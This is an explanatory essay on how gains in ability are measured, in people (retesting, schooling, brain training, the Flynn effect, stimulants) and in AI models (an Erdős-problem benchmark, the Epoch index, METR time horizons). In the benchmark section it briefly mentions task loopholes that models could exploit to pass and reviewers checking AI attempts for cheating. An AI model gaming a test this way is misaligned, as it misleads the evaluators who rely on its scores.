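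McGinn applied this to consciousness in *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989). He called a mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts can't lead it to understand that property. People learn about consciousness only by looking inward and about brain tissue only by observing it. McGinn concluded that neither method can give them the concept that would connect the two.

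McGinn also thought that the connection was entirely natural, and this is a good answer to Deutsch's charge of supernaturalism. Calculus isn't supernatural just because a cat can't understand it. The limit is in the cat, and the same could be true of us. Deutsch could reply that people form concepts by guessing as well as by looking inward or outward. Physicists arrived at curved space-time by proposing an idea that nobody had observed and then testing it. McGinn's argument is weaker if people can guess any idea, but a brain that evolved for other purposes might never produce some guesses.

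Neither side can settle the matter with an example, because nobody could state a thought that people can't have. Even if people have fixed limits, machines would have limits too. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) predicts that AI will go well beyond human intelligence but notes that physics and the difficulty of some computations would still constrain it.

### Testing practical reach on unsolved problems

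Practical reach is easier to test. An evaluator could look for a machine that solves problems that capable people have worked hard on and failed to solve, then check whether it succeeded only because it was faster, knew more or made more attempts. Mathematics suits this well because a computer can check a proof and mathematicians keep records of unsolved problems.

In September 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI released a benchmark of 68 conjectures that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős had posed or made popular. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues such problems, chose the ones he thought most interesting and difficult from 652 that were still open in August. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) explains that a model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The model gets one attempt,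 with $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. It has no internet access but can search a collection of 476,000 mathematics papers.

GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. In the same run Astra also disproved a third conjecture, but this cost $405. Epoch had metered the model at about half its real price, which let it overspend, so the result doesn't count towards the score.

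Epoch then made further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups. Counting every attempt, Astra solved five of the 68.

| Problem | Question | Result | Successful attempts | Cheapest solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If all the subsets of a set of whole numbers have different sums, how small can its largest number be? | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 |
| 74 | Can a network need infinitely many colours if every finite part almost manages with two? | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 |
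| 126 | Must the sums of pairs from a large set of numbers have many different prime factors? | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 |
| 548 | Does a network with enough links contain every branching pattern of a given size? | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Can the number of links a network may have before a pattern must appear grow at any rate in a certain range? | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1 concerns sets of positive whole numbers in which every selection has a different total, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. The set 3, 5, 6 and 7 also has this property, and its largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that in any such set of n numbers, the largest can't be less than some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The question dates from 1931, when he was 18. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that, whatever fraction is chosen, some set has a largest number below that fraction of 2ⁿ.

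All these attempts cost more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official run. They included 172 attempts at 56 of the conjectures that Astra never solved. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures by any method, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of those solutions came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. The 17 can't be compared with the official score of two, because the solvers didn't have to keep to Epoch's budget.

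### Search or better thinking

A machine could solve problems like these without thinking better than mathematicians do, by trying many more combinations of known ideas. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that solutions to open problems often recombine existing techniques, and that a small change everyone had missed may be enough to solve even a famous problem. Astra's proof of problem 548, which had been open since 1962, is a short counting argument. Mathematicians could presumably have found it, so the fact that Astra found it first doesn't show that it was beyond their practical reach.

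Astra also had advantages in knowledge and speed. A language model's training data covers more than any mathematician has read, and in a few hours the model may do far more trial and error than a person could. Companies can also hide how much searching they did by announcing only their successes. When OpenAI announced in August that Astra had made ten mathematical advances, it didn't disclose how many problems the model had failed to solve, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*. Earlier in the year, a Google DeepMind system solved 9 of 353 Erdős problems, as Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports, but many problems in such collections are obscure and had received little attention.

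Sometimes the obstacle was that nobody had asked a model for the result. The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that two other models, Sol and Fable, reproduced one of the ten advances in their ordinary chat interfaces once people knew to ask for it.

Epoch's results contain some evidence of better thinking. Astra solved problems 74 and 126 every time it tried, and Sol failed at both. Astra's six solutions to problem 74 used three different arguments, so its success didn't depend on a lucky search. A gap of two problems to none could easily be chance if each model had the same small probability of solving each problem, but then Astra would be unlikely to succeed on every attempt. Sol's prices are about half of Astra's, so it could write roughly twice as much text for its $300. This suggests Astra gives better answers for the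 same money, although price is only a rough guide to computation and the newer model may also know more.

Mathematicians have also praised the ideas in some AI proofs. In May, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how often the same distance can occur among points on a plane, using methods from a distant branch of mathematics. Tim Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the paper to a leading journal without hesitation. Experts had generally believed the conjecture, which may have discouraged them from looking for a counterexample. They understood the proof and improved on the result within weeks, so the proof gives no reason to think people could never have had the idea.

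A better test of practical reach would be to keep raising the weaker model's budget. If Sol could solve problems 74 and 126 with $3,000 each, Astra's advantage would be efficiency, and a buyer could make up for it by spending more. If Sol still failed at $30,000 and $300,000, and its results on other problems had also stopped improving, the two problems would probably be beyond its practical reach. Adamczewski and Bloom have called for experiments on how the number of solutions grows with the budget, but so far have made their larger attempts only with Astra.

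## When a higher test score is a gain in human ability

An evaluator can run an AI model on the same problem many times from the same starting point, but a person who retakes a test remembers something of the first attempt. She may do better because she recognises the questions, tries harder or has worked out what the examiner wants, so a higher score may not mean that her ability has improved.

### What else can raise a score

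Practice alone can raise test scores. *Retesting in Selection* (Hausknecht et al., 2007) pooled results for about 134,000 people who had taken an ability test more than once. Scores rose by an average of 0.26 standard deviations, or about 4 IQ points, and by more if people had coaching or took an identical test again. If researchers tested students before and after giving them a pill, with no placebo group, they would probably find a gain even if the pill had no effect.

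Effort also affects scores, though it's less clear how much. *Role of test motivation in intelligence testing* (Duckworth et al., 2011) pooled experiments in which testers offered rewards for good scores. The rewards raised scores by 0.64 standard deviations, or nearly 10 IQ points. Some of those experiments came from a psychologist who later pleaded guilty to research fraud, so the true effect may well be smaller.

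People also interpret the same question differently. James Flynn, a political scientist who studied IQ scores, liked to use the example of a test question about what dogs and rabbits have in common. Someone who says that you use dogs to hunt rabbits gives a sensible answer, but the test's author wanted to hear that both are mammals. *The cultural construction of "executive function"* (2025) compared British children with children in rural communities in Bolivia and in Kunene, in southern Africa, on tests that psychologists use to measure control of attention and behaviour. The British children gave far more of the standard responses. The paper concluded that the tests measure a mix of a universal capacity for control and culturally specific ways of responding.

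Finally, a gain can be real but narrow, as when a pupil crams vocabulary and her IQ score rises although she reasons no better.

### Measurement invariance and transfer

Suppose Mira and Tom have the same reasoning ability, but Mira has spent a week rehearsing number series and Tom has never seen one. They both take a test of 40 number series, and then 40 equally hard puzzles of a kind that neither has met. If the items are one unit above their ability on the ability curve, each of them would have a 27% chance of solving a given item without rehearsal. Rehearsal has taught Mira a few tricks that make number series one unit easier for her, so her chance on each of those is 50%.

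| | Expected score on number series | Expected score on new puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Mira | 20 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Tom | 11 of 40 | 11 of 40 |

Measurement invariance means that a score reflects the same ability in the same way across the two groups or occasions being compared. If it holds, people of equal ability have the same expected score. It fails for the number series, because scores of 20 and 11 reflect the same ability.

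The new puzzles test for transfer, which is improvement on tasks a person did not train on, and Mira shows none. Psychologists call transfer "near" when the new tasks resemble the trained ones and "far" when they don't. Far transfer is better evidence of a gain in a general ability, since tricks for number series are unlikely to help someone understand a difficult paragraph.

Researchers who have several tests from each of two groups can check invariance statistically. They assume that a person's expected score on each test follows a straight line:

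expected score = τ + λ × ability

Here λ (lambda), the loading, is how strongly the test score depends on the ability, and τ (tau) is the score expected from someone of average ability in the first group. If both groups have the same τ and λ on every test, any difference between their average scores must come from a difference in the ability. The gain on each test should then be proportional to its loading. In this invented example, ability has risen by half a standard deviation.

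| Test | Loading (λ) | Gain if only ability rose | Gain observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrices | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Vocabulary | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Similarities | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.90 |

The similarities score has risen by 0.70 standard deviations more than the ability can explain, so τ has changed for that test. Perhaps schools have begun to teach children to put things into categories. The ability did rise, but adding up the three scores would greatly overestimate the gain. Ability can therefore improve even when invariance fails. Passing the check doesn't prove that ability rose either, because extra effort could produce the same pattern if it helped most on the tests with the highest loadings.

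### How much a year of school adds

The minister who says that an extra year of school made pupils more intelligent must first account for the fact that children who do well on intelligence tests tend to stay in school longer. People with more schooling would therefore score higher even if school had no effect. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence?*, pooled 142 results on more than 600,000 people from studies that used one of three methods to account for this.

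| Design | People | IQ points per extra year | After correction for publication bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusting for an earlier intelligence test | 51,645 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Changes in the law on compulsory schooling | 456,963 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Birthday cut-offs for starting school | 107,204 | 5.2 | 4.2 |

The largest gain came from studies that compare children born on either side of a school-entry cut-off date. Two children born a few days apart are almost the same age, but one may be a full school year ahead. Most of these studies tested children of about ten, and many of the tests covered material that schools teach directly, such as reading and arithmetic. The gain was 6.2 points on tests of taught material and 3.8 on the others. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no study of this kind that checked whether the gain lasted into adulthood.

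The design also fails if parents or schools ignore the cut-off. *Assigned vs. observed relative age*, a study of early school entry, found that a group of third-graders outscored a group of second-graders on every cognitive measure. The extra schooling may have helped, but if adults let only unusually able children start early, those children would have scored well anyway. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob excluded five studies that didn't report dealing with such problems.

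Adjusting for an earlier test gives the smallest estimate, and even that may be too high. Suppose two children both score 110 at the age of ten, but one of them had a bad day and would normally score 115. She is more likely to go to university, and if she scores 115 as an adult, her 5-point gain looks like an effect of university even though her ability hasn't changed. Eriksson, Sorjonen and colleagues (2024), in *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect*, corrected for this in data on British people born in 1970. They also allowed for the limits of the adult numeracy test, which had only 23 possible scores and couldn't show further improvement in the ablest people. The estimate for a year of higher education fell from about 1 point to 0.4.

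Changes in compulsory schooling laws are the best evidence for the minister, because the government decides who stays on. In the 1960s Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, at different times in different districts. Brinch and Galloway (2012) compared men from these districts, using intelligence tests taken at about 19 on entering military service, and estimated a gain of 3.7 IQ points for each extra year of school. Across all the studies of such laws, the average gain was 2.1 points per year (margin of error about 0.9 to 3.2). People in these studies were tested at an average age of 48, and the effect was no smaller in older groups. The estimate applies to pupils who would otherwise have left as early as possible, so it may not hold for an extra year at university.

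Other methods give a similar order of magnitude. *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease* used genetic variants associated with longer schooling as a kind of natural experiment and found a gain of 0.16 standard deviations, or 2.4 IQ points, per year of schooling. Some of those variants may affect intelligence directly, which would inflate the figure. Estimates from individual studies vary much more, from 1 to 10.8 points a year, according to *Students' intelligence test results after six and sixteen months of irregular schooling*.

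Ritchie and Tucker-Drob know of no rigorous study of whether the gains add up from year to year, and they think it likely that each further year adds less. Multiplying any of these figures by 12 therefore would not reliably estimate the effect of a whole school career.

### Whether schooling raises g

These studies are strong evidence that schooling raises test scores, but much weaker evidence that it raises the general factor, g, because nearly all of them analysed tests one at a time. In *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015) examined whether the gain is in g or in more specific abilities. They used data on 1,091 people from the Edinburgh area, most of whom had taken an intelligence test at 11, in 1947. At about 70, the participants took ten tests of reasoning, memory, speed and other abilities.

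The researchers compared three statistical models. In model A, schooling raises g, and every test score rises with it. In model B, schooling raises g and also directly improves a few particular skills. In model C, schooling improves particular skills without raising g. All three models fitted the data well, but C fitted best. It beat A by 19.1 points and B by 9.9 on a standard index of fit that includes a penalty for unnecessary complexity.

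In model C, schooling was linked to scores on seven of the ten tests. The strongest link was with remembering a story, where each extra year of school went with a score about 0.13 standard deviations higher (2 IQ points). Schooling had no direct link with the three tests that involve holding digits, letters or positions in mind for a few seconds. An earlier study of the same people also found that those with more schooling did not react faster.

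This result favours particular skills over g, but only narrowly. When the researchers adjusted every test for the person's score at 11, the lead of C over B shrank to 1.8, which is usually considered too small to choose between models. They had only one childhood test, so they couldn't measure how each person's g had changed. Nearly 60 years had passed between the two rounds of testing, and an early gain in g could have faded in that time.

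Researchers who think that g is not a cause of anything have a theoretical reply. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* explains that if g emerges from links among narrower abilities, as in mutualism, schooling wouldn't be expected to act on g directly. On that view, a broad improvement would look like model C. The reply is a good one, and gains on seven tests out of ten cover more than a single skill. But if gains spread between abilities, some of the benefit should have reached the three short-term memory tests over six decades, and it apparently didn't.

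Two later studies used laws that raised the school-leaving age to examine the effects of education. *Education Is Positively and Causally Linked With Spatial Navigation Ability* measured how well people found their way in a video game and concluded that education improves navigation. Schools don't usually teach wayfinding, so this looks like transfer, although people with more schooling may also have taken jobs that involve more travel. *No effect of additional education on long-term brain structure* examined the British law of 1972, which kept almost all 15-year-olds in school for another year. Brain scans decades later showed no difference in structure between people born just before and just after the cut-off. Someone can learn a great deal without any change that a scanner would detect 40 years later, so the scans are weak evidence about what the pupils could do.

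### Working-memory and brain training

Brain training should give a clearer answer than schooling, because researchers can assign it at random and know exactly what people practised. Interest grew after Jaeggi and colleagues published *Improving fluid intelligence with training on working memory* in 2008. Their volunteers practised the dual n-back, a task in which they watched a square move around a screen while listening to a series of letters, and responded whenever the position or the letter matched the one a certain number of steps earlier. The number of steps increased as they improved. After 8 to 19 days, trained volunteers had gained more than untrained ones on tests of reasoning with abstract patterns, and those who trained for longer gained more.

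That would be far transfer to the ability closest to what most people mean by intelligence. But in 2009, David Moody pointed out that most of the volunteers had only ten minutes for a reasoning test that normally allows 45. The items get harder as the test goes on, so few people would have reached the ones that demand the most reasoning.

The untrained volunteers also had nothing to do between the two tests and no reason to expect an improvement. In *Placebo effects in cognitive training* (2016), Foroughi and colleagues showed how much expectation can matter. They recruited students with two flyers, one of which suggested that training could raise intelligence. Everyone then did the same hour of n-back training. Students who had answered the suggestive flyer improved by the equivalent of 5 to 10 IQ points, and the others did not improve. An hour of training is too short to plausibly explain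 that gain, although the two groups may have differed to begin with because the students chose which flyer to answer.

A better trial gives the control group another activity that seems just as worthwhile. *Working Memory Training Does Not Improve Performance on Measures of Intelligence* (Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme, 2016) pooled 145 comparisons and found that training improved results on other working-memory tasks. When the control group had also received some treatment, there was no convincing improvement in reasoning, verbal ability, reading comprehension or arithmetic. *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala and colleagues, 2019) combined several earlier meta-analyses, including ones on video games and music lessons. It found near transfer, but after allowing for placebo effects and unpublished results, it found that the average far transfer was zero.

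Commercial brain-training games have a similar record. In *Putting brain training to the test* (2010), Owen and colleagues had 11,430 people train online for six weeks. The volunteers got better at every game they practised but gained nothing on untrained tests, even tests of closely related abilities. The ACTIVE trial's speed training likewise did little for older people's memory or reasoning.

Some researchers still defend training. Au and colleagues (2015) pooled 20 studies of n-back training in young adults and found a gain in fluid reasoning of 0.24 standard deviations, or 3 to 4 IQ points. They replied to critics that control groups given an alternative activity improved no more than those without one, so expectation probably did not cause the gain in the trained groups. Ritchie and colleagues also cite a 2014 meta-analysis by Karbach and Verhaeghen that was more favourable to training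 in older adults.

Control groups do rule out one explanation, but volunteers who do a hard task for weeks may still try harder on the final test than people who played an easy game. A more serious problem for the supporters is that the effect on reasoning is smaller in better trials, while the effect on similar memory tasks remains. This is what we would expect if people were learning to do the tasks, much as Mira learned to do number series.

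### The Flynn effect

Intelligence-test scores rose more in the twentieth century than any school reform or training course has raised them. New test norms hid the rise because publishers reset the average score to 100 each time. James Flynn noticed it by comparing the scores of people who had taken both an old and a new version of a test. In 1984 he calculated that Americans had gained nearly 14 points between 1932 and 1978. Pietschnig and Voracek's *One Century of Global IQ Gains* (2015) combined results for almost four million people in 31 countries, from 1909 to 2013. Overall scores rose by about 2.8 points a decade, fluid-reasoning scores by 4.1, and acquired-knowledge scores by 2.1.

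If scores rise by 2.8 points a decade, a person of average ability in 1913 would score about 72 by the norms of 2013. Psychologists treat a score of about 70 as one sign of an intellectual disability. Our great-grandparents ran farms, businesses and governments, so it's hard to believe that half of them were near or below that level. Flynn thought this reading of the scores was absurd.

In *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?*, Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues (2004) checked whether a rise in the underlying abilities could account for the gains in five sets of scores from the Netherlands, Denmark and Estonia, each covering an earlier and a later generation. In general it could not. Their models fitted the data much worse when they required people of equal ability to have the same expected score in both generations. Some tests had become easier for people of a given ability,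 like the similarities test in the invented example above.

Mark Fox and Ainsley Mitchum proposed in 2013 that test-takers have become readier to look for abstract relations. Someone from an earlier generation might look for a triangle that matches another triangle, while a modern test-taker more readily sees that a triangle in one row plays the same part as a circle in the next. *Confirming the Cognition of Rising Scores* used this idea to predict which items in a series-completion test would show the largest gains. This is more convincing evidence than a general appeal to modern life, because the prediction could easily have failed.

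Ritchie and colleagues cite a 2013 meta-analysis in which gains tended to be smaller on the tests most closely tied to g. Yet scores for fluid reasoning, which is usually closely tied to g, rose the fastest. These findings are hard to reconcile, and the check for invariance is probably the better guide because it uses the whole pattern of scores.

Flynn accepted that the gains were not a simple rise in g but thought they were still meaningful. People had learned to classify, to reason about hypothetical cases and to use logic on things they couldn't see or touch. He regarded that as a real change in how people think, brought about by schooling and more demanding work. Wicherts and colleagues showed that higher abilities can't fully explain the gains, but some abilities could still have risen. Someone who can solve a kind of problem that her grandmother couldn't has gained something, even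 if her grandmother could have learned it in an afternoon.

### Falling scores

In several rich countries, the rise in test scores has stopped or reversed. Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2018), in *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused*, studied more than 700,000 Norwegian men who took the same military test. Scores rose among those born up to about 1975 and fell among those born later. The same rise and fall appeared when they compared brothers. Because brothers have the same parents, a change in which families have children can't explain the pattern, so something in the environment must have changed.

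The German decline is especially relevant because researchers tested it for invariance. *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)* compared 15-year-olds who solved figure puzzles in 2012, 2018 and 2022 as part of PISA, the international survey of school pupils. Pupils worked on paper in 2012 and on computers afterwards, which could have made some items harder. The researchers separated such changes from changes in the ability itself and still found a decline.

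Even so, pupils' ability may not have declined. PISA results have no consequences for the pupils, and trying a little less hard on every puzzle might affect their scores in much the same way as reasoning a little less well. The 2022 group had also experienced the pandemic school closures. *Students' intelligence test results after six and sixteen months of irregular schooling* reports that other German pupils tested in 2020 had already scored well below earlier groups, but researchers can't easily separate the effect of the closures from a longer decline.

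Not everyone accepts that there is a general reversal. According to *To g or Not to g?*, some researchers find it plausible that gains have slowed but suspect that apparent falls are due to methodological problems. The direction can also depend on the test. Dworak, Revelle and Condon (2023) examined scores from nearly 400,000 American adults who took tests online between 2006 and 2018. Scores fell for matrices, verbal reasoning, and letter and number series, but rose for mentally rotating objects. If a single general ability had fallen, we would expect all of these scores to fall. However, the participants were volunteers, and the kind of person who volunteers may have changed over the years.

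### Stimulants in healthy people

Drug trials avoid most of the difficulties of studying generations and schools, because the drug and the placebo can come in identical capsules and neither participants nor researchers need to know who took which. Roberts and colleagues pooled 47 such studies of single doses in *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (2020).

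| Drug | Average effect over all tests | What improved |
|---|---|---|
| Methylphenidate | 0.21 | Recall (0.43), sustained attention (0.42), inhibiting a response (0.27) |
| Modafinil | 0.12 | Updating what one holds in memory (0.28) |
| Dextroamphetamine | None found | Nothing reliably |

These effects are in standard deviations. Modafinil's effect would move a typical student from the 50th percentile to about the 55th, which is probably less than many students hope for when they take the drugs before an exam.

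Individual trials show why the averages are hard to interpret. Batistela, Bueno and colleagues (2016), in *Methylphenidate as a cognitive enhancer in healthy young people*, gave 36 young men a placebo or one of three doses of methylphenidate. The trial found no effect on any test of attention, memory or planning, but the men on the two higher doses reported greater well-being. The researchers suggest that feeling better may persuade people that they are thinking better. The trial is weak evidence that the drug doesn't work, because with nine men in each group it would probably have missed any effect smaller than about 1.4 standard deviations. On the test of sustained attention, every man got all 64 answers right, so no score could have improved.

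Müller, Rowe and colleagues made their tests harder for this reason in *Effects of modafinil on non-verbal cognition, task enjoyment and creative thinking* (2013). They gave 32 people 200 mg of modafinil and another 32 a placebo, and tested each person only once on the drug or placebo so that practice couldn't affect the comparison. Everyone had slept normally.

| Improved on modafinil | Did not improve |
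|---|---|
| Planning a sequence of moves, mainly on the hardest problems | Repeating digits forwards or backwards |
| Remembering which boxes one has already searched, with ten boxes | Learning which pattern goes with which place |
| Recognising patterns after a 20-minute delay | Recognising patterns straight away |
| | Creativity |

The modafinil group did worse than the placebo group on one measure of creativity, the flexibility of people's ideas. They also enjoyed nearly all the tasks much more.

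Müller and colleagues argue that modafinil did more than make people slow down and check. The group that took it spent no longer on the planning problems but solved them in fewer attempts. The improvement came on the harder problems, where Carroll would have looked for a higher threshold. However, the researchers ran many tests and looked for effects in only one direction, which makes it easier to mistake chance differences for real ones. Enjoyment could also explain the improvement, since people who enjoy a task are likely to put more effort into it, especially when it gets hard.

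The evidence therefore favours small, temporary improvements in some kinds of performance over a general rise in ability. A general rise would bring some benefit on most tests, but tests of digit memory and learning pairs showed none. Motivation could explain part of the improvement. In the knapsack trial, people on stimulants worked harder and did slightly worse, and in the chess trial they thought for longer and lost more games on time.

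Defenders of the drugs can reply that an average can hide larger gains for some people. Batistela and colleagues tested able students from leading universities, and cite work suggesting that methylphenidate helps most when a person's working memory is poor. A drug that did nothing for half the population and raised the other half's scores by 0.4 standard deviations would have an average effect of 0.2. Such a split is quite possible, but to establish it researchers would need to measure people's starting level more than once, to allow for regression to the mean. Even that would not show whether the effect of a single dose predicts the effect of daily use over an academic term.

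### Gains that leave g unchanged

If schooling teaches children to read, calculate and remember what they hear, they are better off even if g, a statistical factor, does not change. Discussing their own result, Ritchie and colleagues say they think that improvements in memory and reasoning may bring important advantages at work and in everyday life even if g stays the same.

The point seems decisive for schooling, because people don't learn to read in order to raise a general factor. Brain training is different because the skill it improves, such as matching a letter with the one four steps back, is worth little unless it helps with something else. A training company's case therefore depends entirely on transfer. A stimulant falls somewhere in between. Better planning for a few hours could be valuable to a surgeon on call, even though it isn't evidence about her general intelligence.

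But people who use this argument often overlook that a rise in scores may not bring the benefits that a higher IQ usually predicts. Much of the interest in IQ comes from what it predicts, such as income, health and length of life. Those predictions come from comparing people whose scores differ for all the usual reasons, including differences in g, so they may not apply to points that someone gained in another way. If pupils' scores rise by 3 points because they have learned to classify things as the examiner wants, there is no reason to expect them to live as long as people who always scored 3 points higher.

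Ritchie and Tucker-Drob say that, as far as they know, nobody has tested whether the IQ points people gain from education improve their lives. One study they cite found that raising the British school-leaving age improved health as well as test scores, but the extra year of school could have improved health in other ways, such as by leading to better-paid jobs. A minister defending the reform would do better to measure the pupils' reading, earnings and health directly than to infer them from IQ scores.

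## How gains in machine ability are measured

The effects of a school reform on earnings and health can take decades to appear. AI companies release new models every few months and need a faster measure, so they usually report the percentage of a benchmark's tasks that a model solved. This percentage is a poor measure of growth in ability. Researchers have built other scales to replace it, including the Epoch Capabilities Index, the time horizon from the non-profit METR, and ADeLe. These three scales define difficulty in quite different ways.

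### Why percentages mislead

A benchmark score can't exceed 100%, so a model that already solves 98% of the tasks can gain at most two points, even if it becomes much more capable. Researchers then switch to a harder benchmark, where the same model might score 27%, and the old and new percentages can't be compared.

A percentage score is also little help in predicting whether a model will answer a particular question correctly. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on problems from the AIME mathematics competition. Zhou and colleagues point out that no one can use this figure to estimate the model's chance of solving a single problem, even one known to be very easy or very hard.

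Some test questions are faulty. Suppose the answer key is wrong for 10 questions out of 100. A model that answers every question correctly scores 90%, so a rise from 80% to 90% could mean that it has stopped making mistakes. A score of 95% would be a warning sign, because the model could reach it only by matching errors in the key. Faults are common even in carefully built tests. When METR (2026) overhauled its 170 tasks in January, it removed 15 and rewrote the definitions of 40 more, so nearly a third were affected. The usual reasons were confusing descriptions, scoring errors, or loopholes that a model could exploit to pass.

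Models may also have seen the answers in training. If a model has memorised the answers to 30 questions out of 100 and can solve half of the rest, it scores 65% instead of 50%. A later model could score higher just because more of the questions had leaked onto the internet by the time it was trained. Kearns cites studies in which trivial changes, such as rewording a question or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, shifted scores sharply. He also cites evidence that companies distorted one popular leaderboard by choosing which results to report.

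Kearns argues that many imperfect benchmarks can together give a good estimate of an ability, because their errors average out. Averaging reduces independent errors, such as mistakes in different answer keys, but not errors that push every score the same way. For example, a model trained on much of the public internet may have seen questions from most public benchmarks, which could raise its scores on all of them.

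### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI combines benchmarks using the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It treats a whole benchmark as if it were one question on an ability curve. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the usual formula:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability and b is the difficulty, as before, and a is the steepness, or how sharply scores rise with ability. A computer searches for the values of θ, b and a that best reproduce all the known scores.

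This lets researchers compare models that have never been tested on the same benchmark. In an invented example, every curve has a steepness of 1, and the old benchmark has a difficulty of 0.

| Model | Old benchmark | New benchmark | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | Not tested | 0 |
| B | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| C | Not tested | 73% | 4 |

Model A scores 50% on the old benchmark, so its ability equals that benchmark's difficulty, which is 0. Model B scores 88% on the old benchmark, which puts its ability at 2. It scores 27% on the new benchmark, which puts it 1 unit below that benchmark's difficulty, so the new benchmark has a difficulty of 3. Model C scores 73% on the new benchmark, which puts it 1 unit above that difficulty, at 4. C is 2 units ahead of B, the same as B's lead over A.

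But the estimate for C now depends on B's scores. If B had seen some of the old questions in training and scored 95% on them, the new benchmark would appear to have a difficulty of 3.9, and C's estimated ability would rise to 4.9 even though C had not changed. Epoch links its benchmarks through many models, so one inflated score matters much less than in this example. The same error would remain, though, if most of the models had seen the old questions.

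A point on the index has meaning only through comparisons, such as with the pace of earlier progress. Epoch could multiply every ability by ten and adjust the difficulties and steepnesses to match without changing any predictions. Epoch estimates that the best models have gained about 14 points a year since late 2024 (an earlier estimate was about 15). OpenAI's internal version of the index gives 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

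Anthropic also has its own ability scale. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) quotes METR's finding that Anthropic's models have gained points 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. This comparison requires a point at the top of the scale to be worth as much as a point lower down, which a correct ranking of the models doesn't guarantee. For example, if three yearly models score 100, 110 and 130, the rate of progress has doubled, but another scale could rank them in the same order and score them 100, 110 and 120, which would make progress steady. The ability curve gives a reason to prefer one spacing over another only if it describes strong and weak models equally well.

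The cause of Anthropic's acceleration is harder to check. METR attributes most of it to the company's use of AI in research. The writer Naam notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that Anthropic was also catching up with its rivals for much of that time. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't judge between these explanations.

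A high value on the index also does not mean that a model is good enough for a given job. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch gave six models real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest values on the index.

### METR's time horizon

METR measures a task's difficulty by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure.

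1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks as quickly as they can. They have about five years' experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI.
2. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long.
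3. The AI model attempts each task six times, and reviewers check its attempts for cheating.
4. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results, with success falling as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model with this horizon has an even chance of success across two-hour tasks on average, but its chance on each task varies. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

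METR requires each task to be a coherent piece of work. Solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems counts as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could divide the problems between them. A long task is one such as repairing a complicated program, where each repair reveals a new fault and the engineer has to remember what she has tried.

### The figures for Claude Opus 4.5

On METR's older set of tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 289 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. These two numbers are enough to reconstruct the whole curve relating its success rate to task length.

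The calculation uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of success. At a 50% chance of success, the odds are 1 to 1 and the log-odds are 0. At 80%, the odds are 4 to 1 and the log-odds are 1.386. A task of 289 minutes is 10.7 times as long as one of 27 minutes, which is 3.42 doublings. Each doubling of length therefore lowers the log-odds by 1.386 ÷ 3.42, or about 0.405, which cuts the odds of success by a third.

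An eight-hour task lasts 480 minutes, which is 1.66 times as long as 289 minutes, or 0.73 doublings longer. The log-odds of success are −0.73 × 0.405, or about −0.30, so the chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^0.30), or about 43%.

| Length of task for a person | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 16 hours | 33% |
| 40 hours | 22% |

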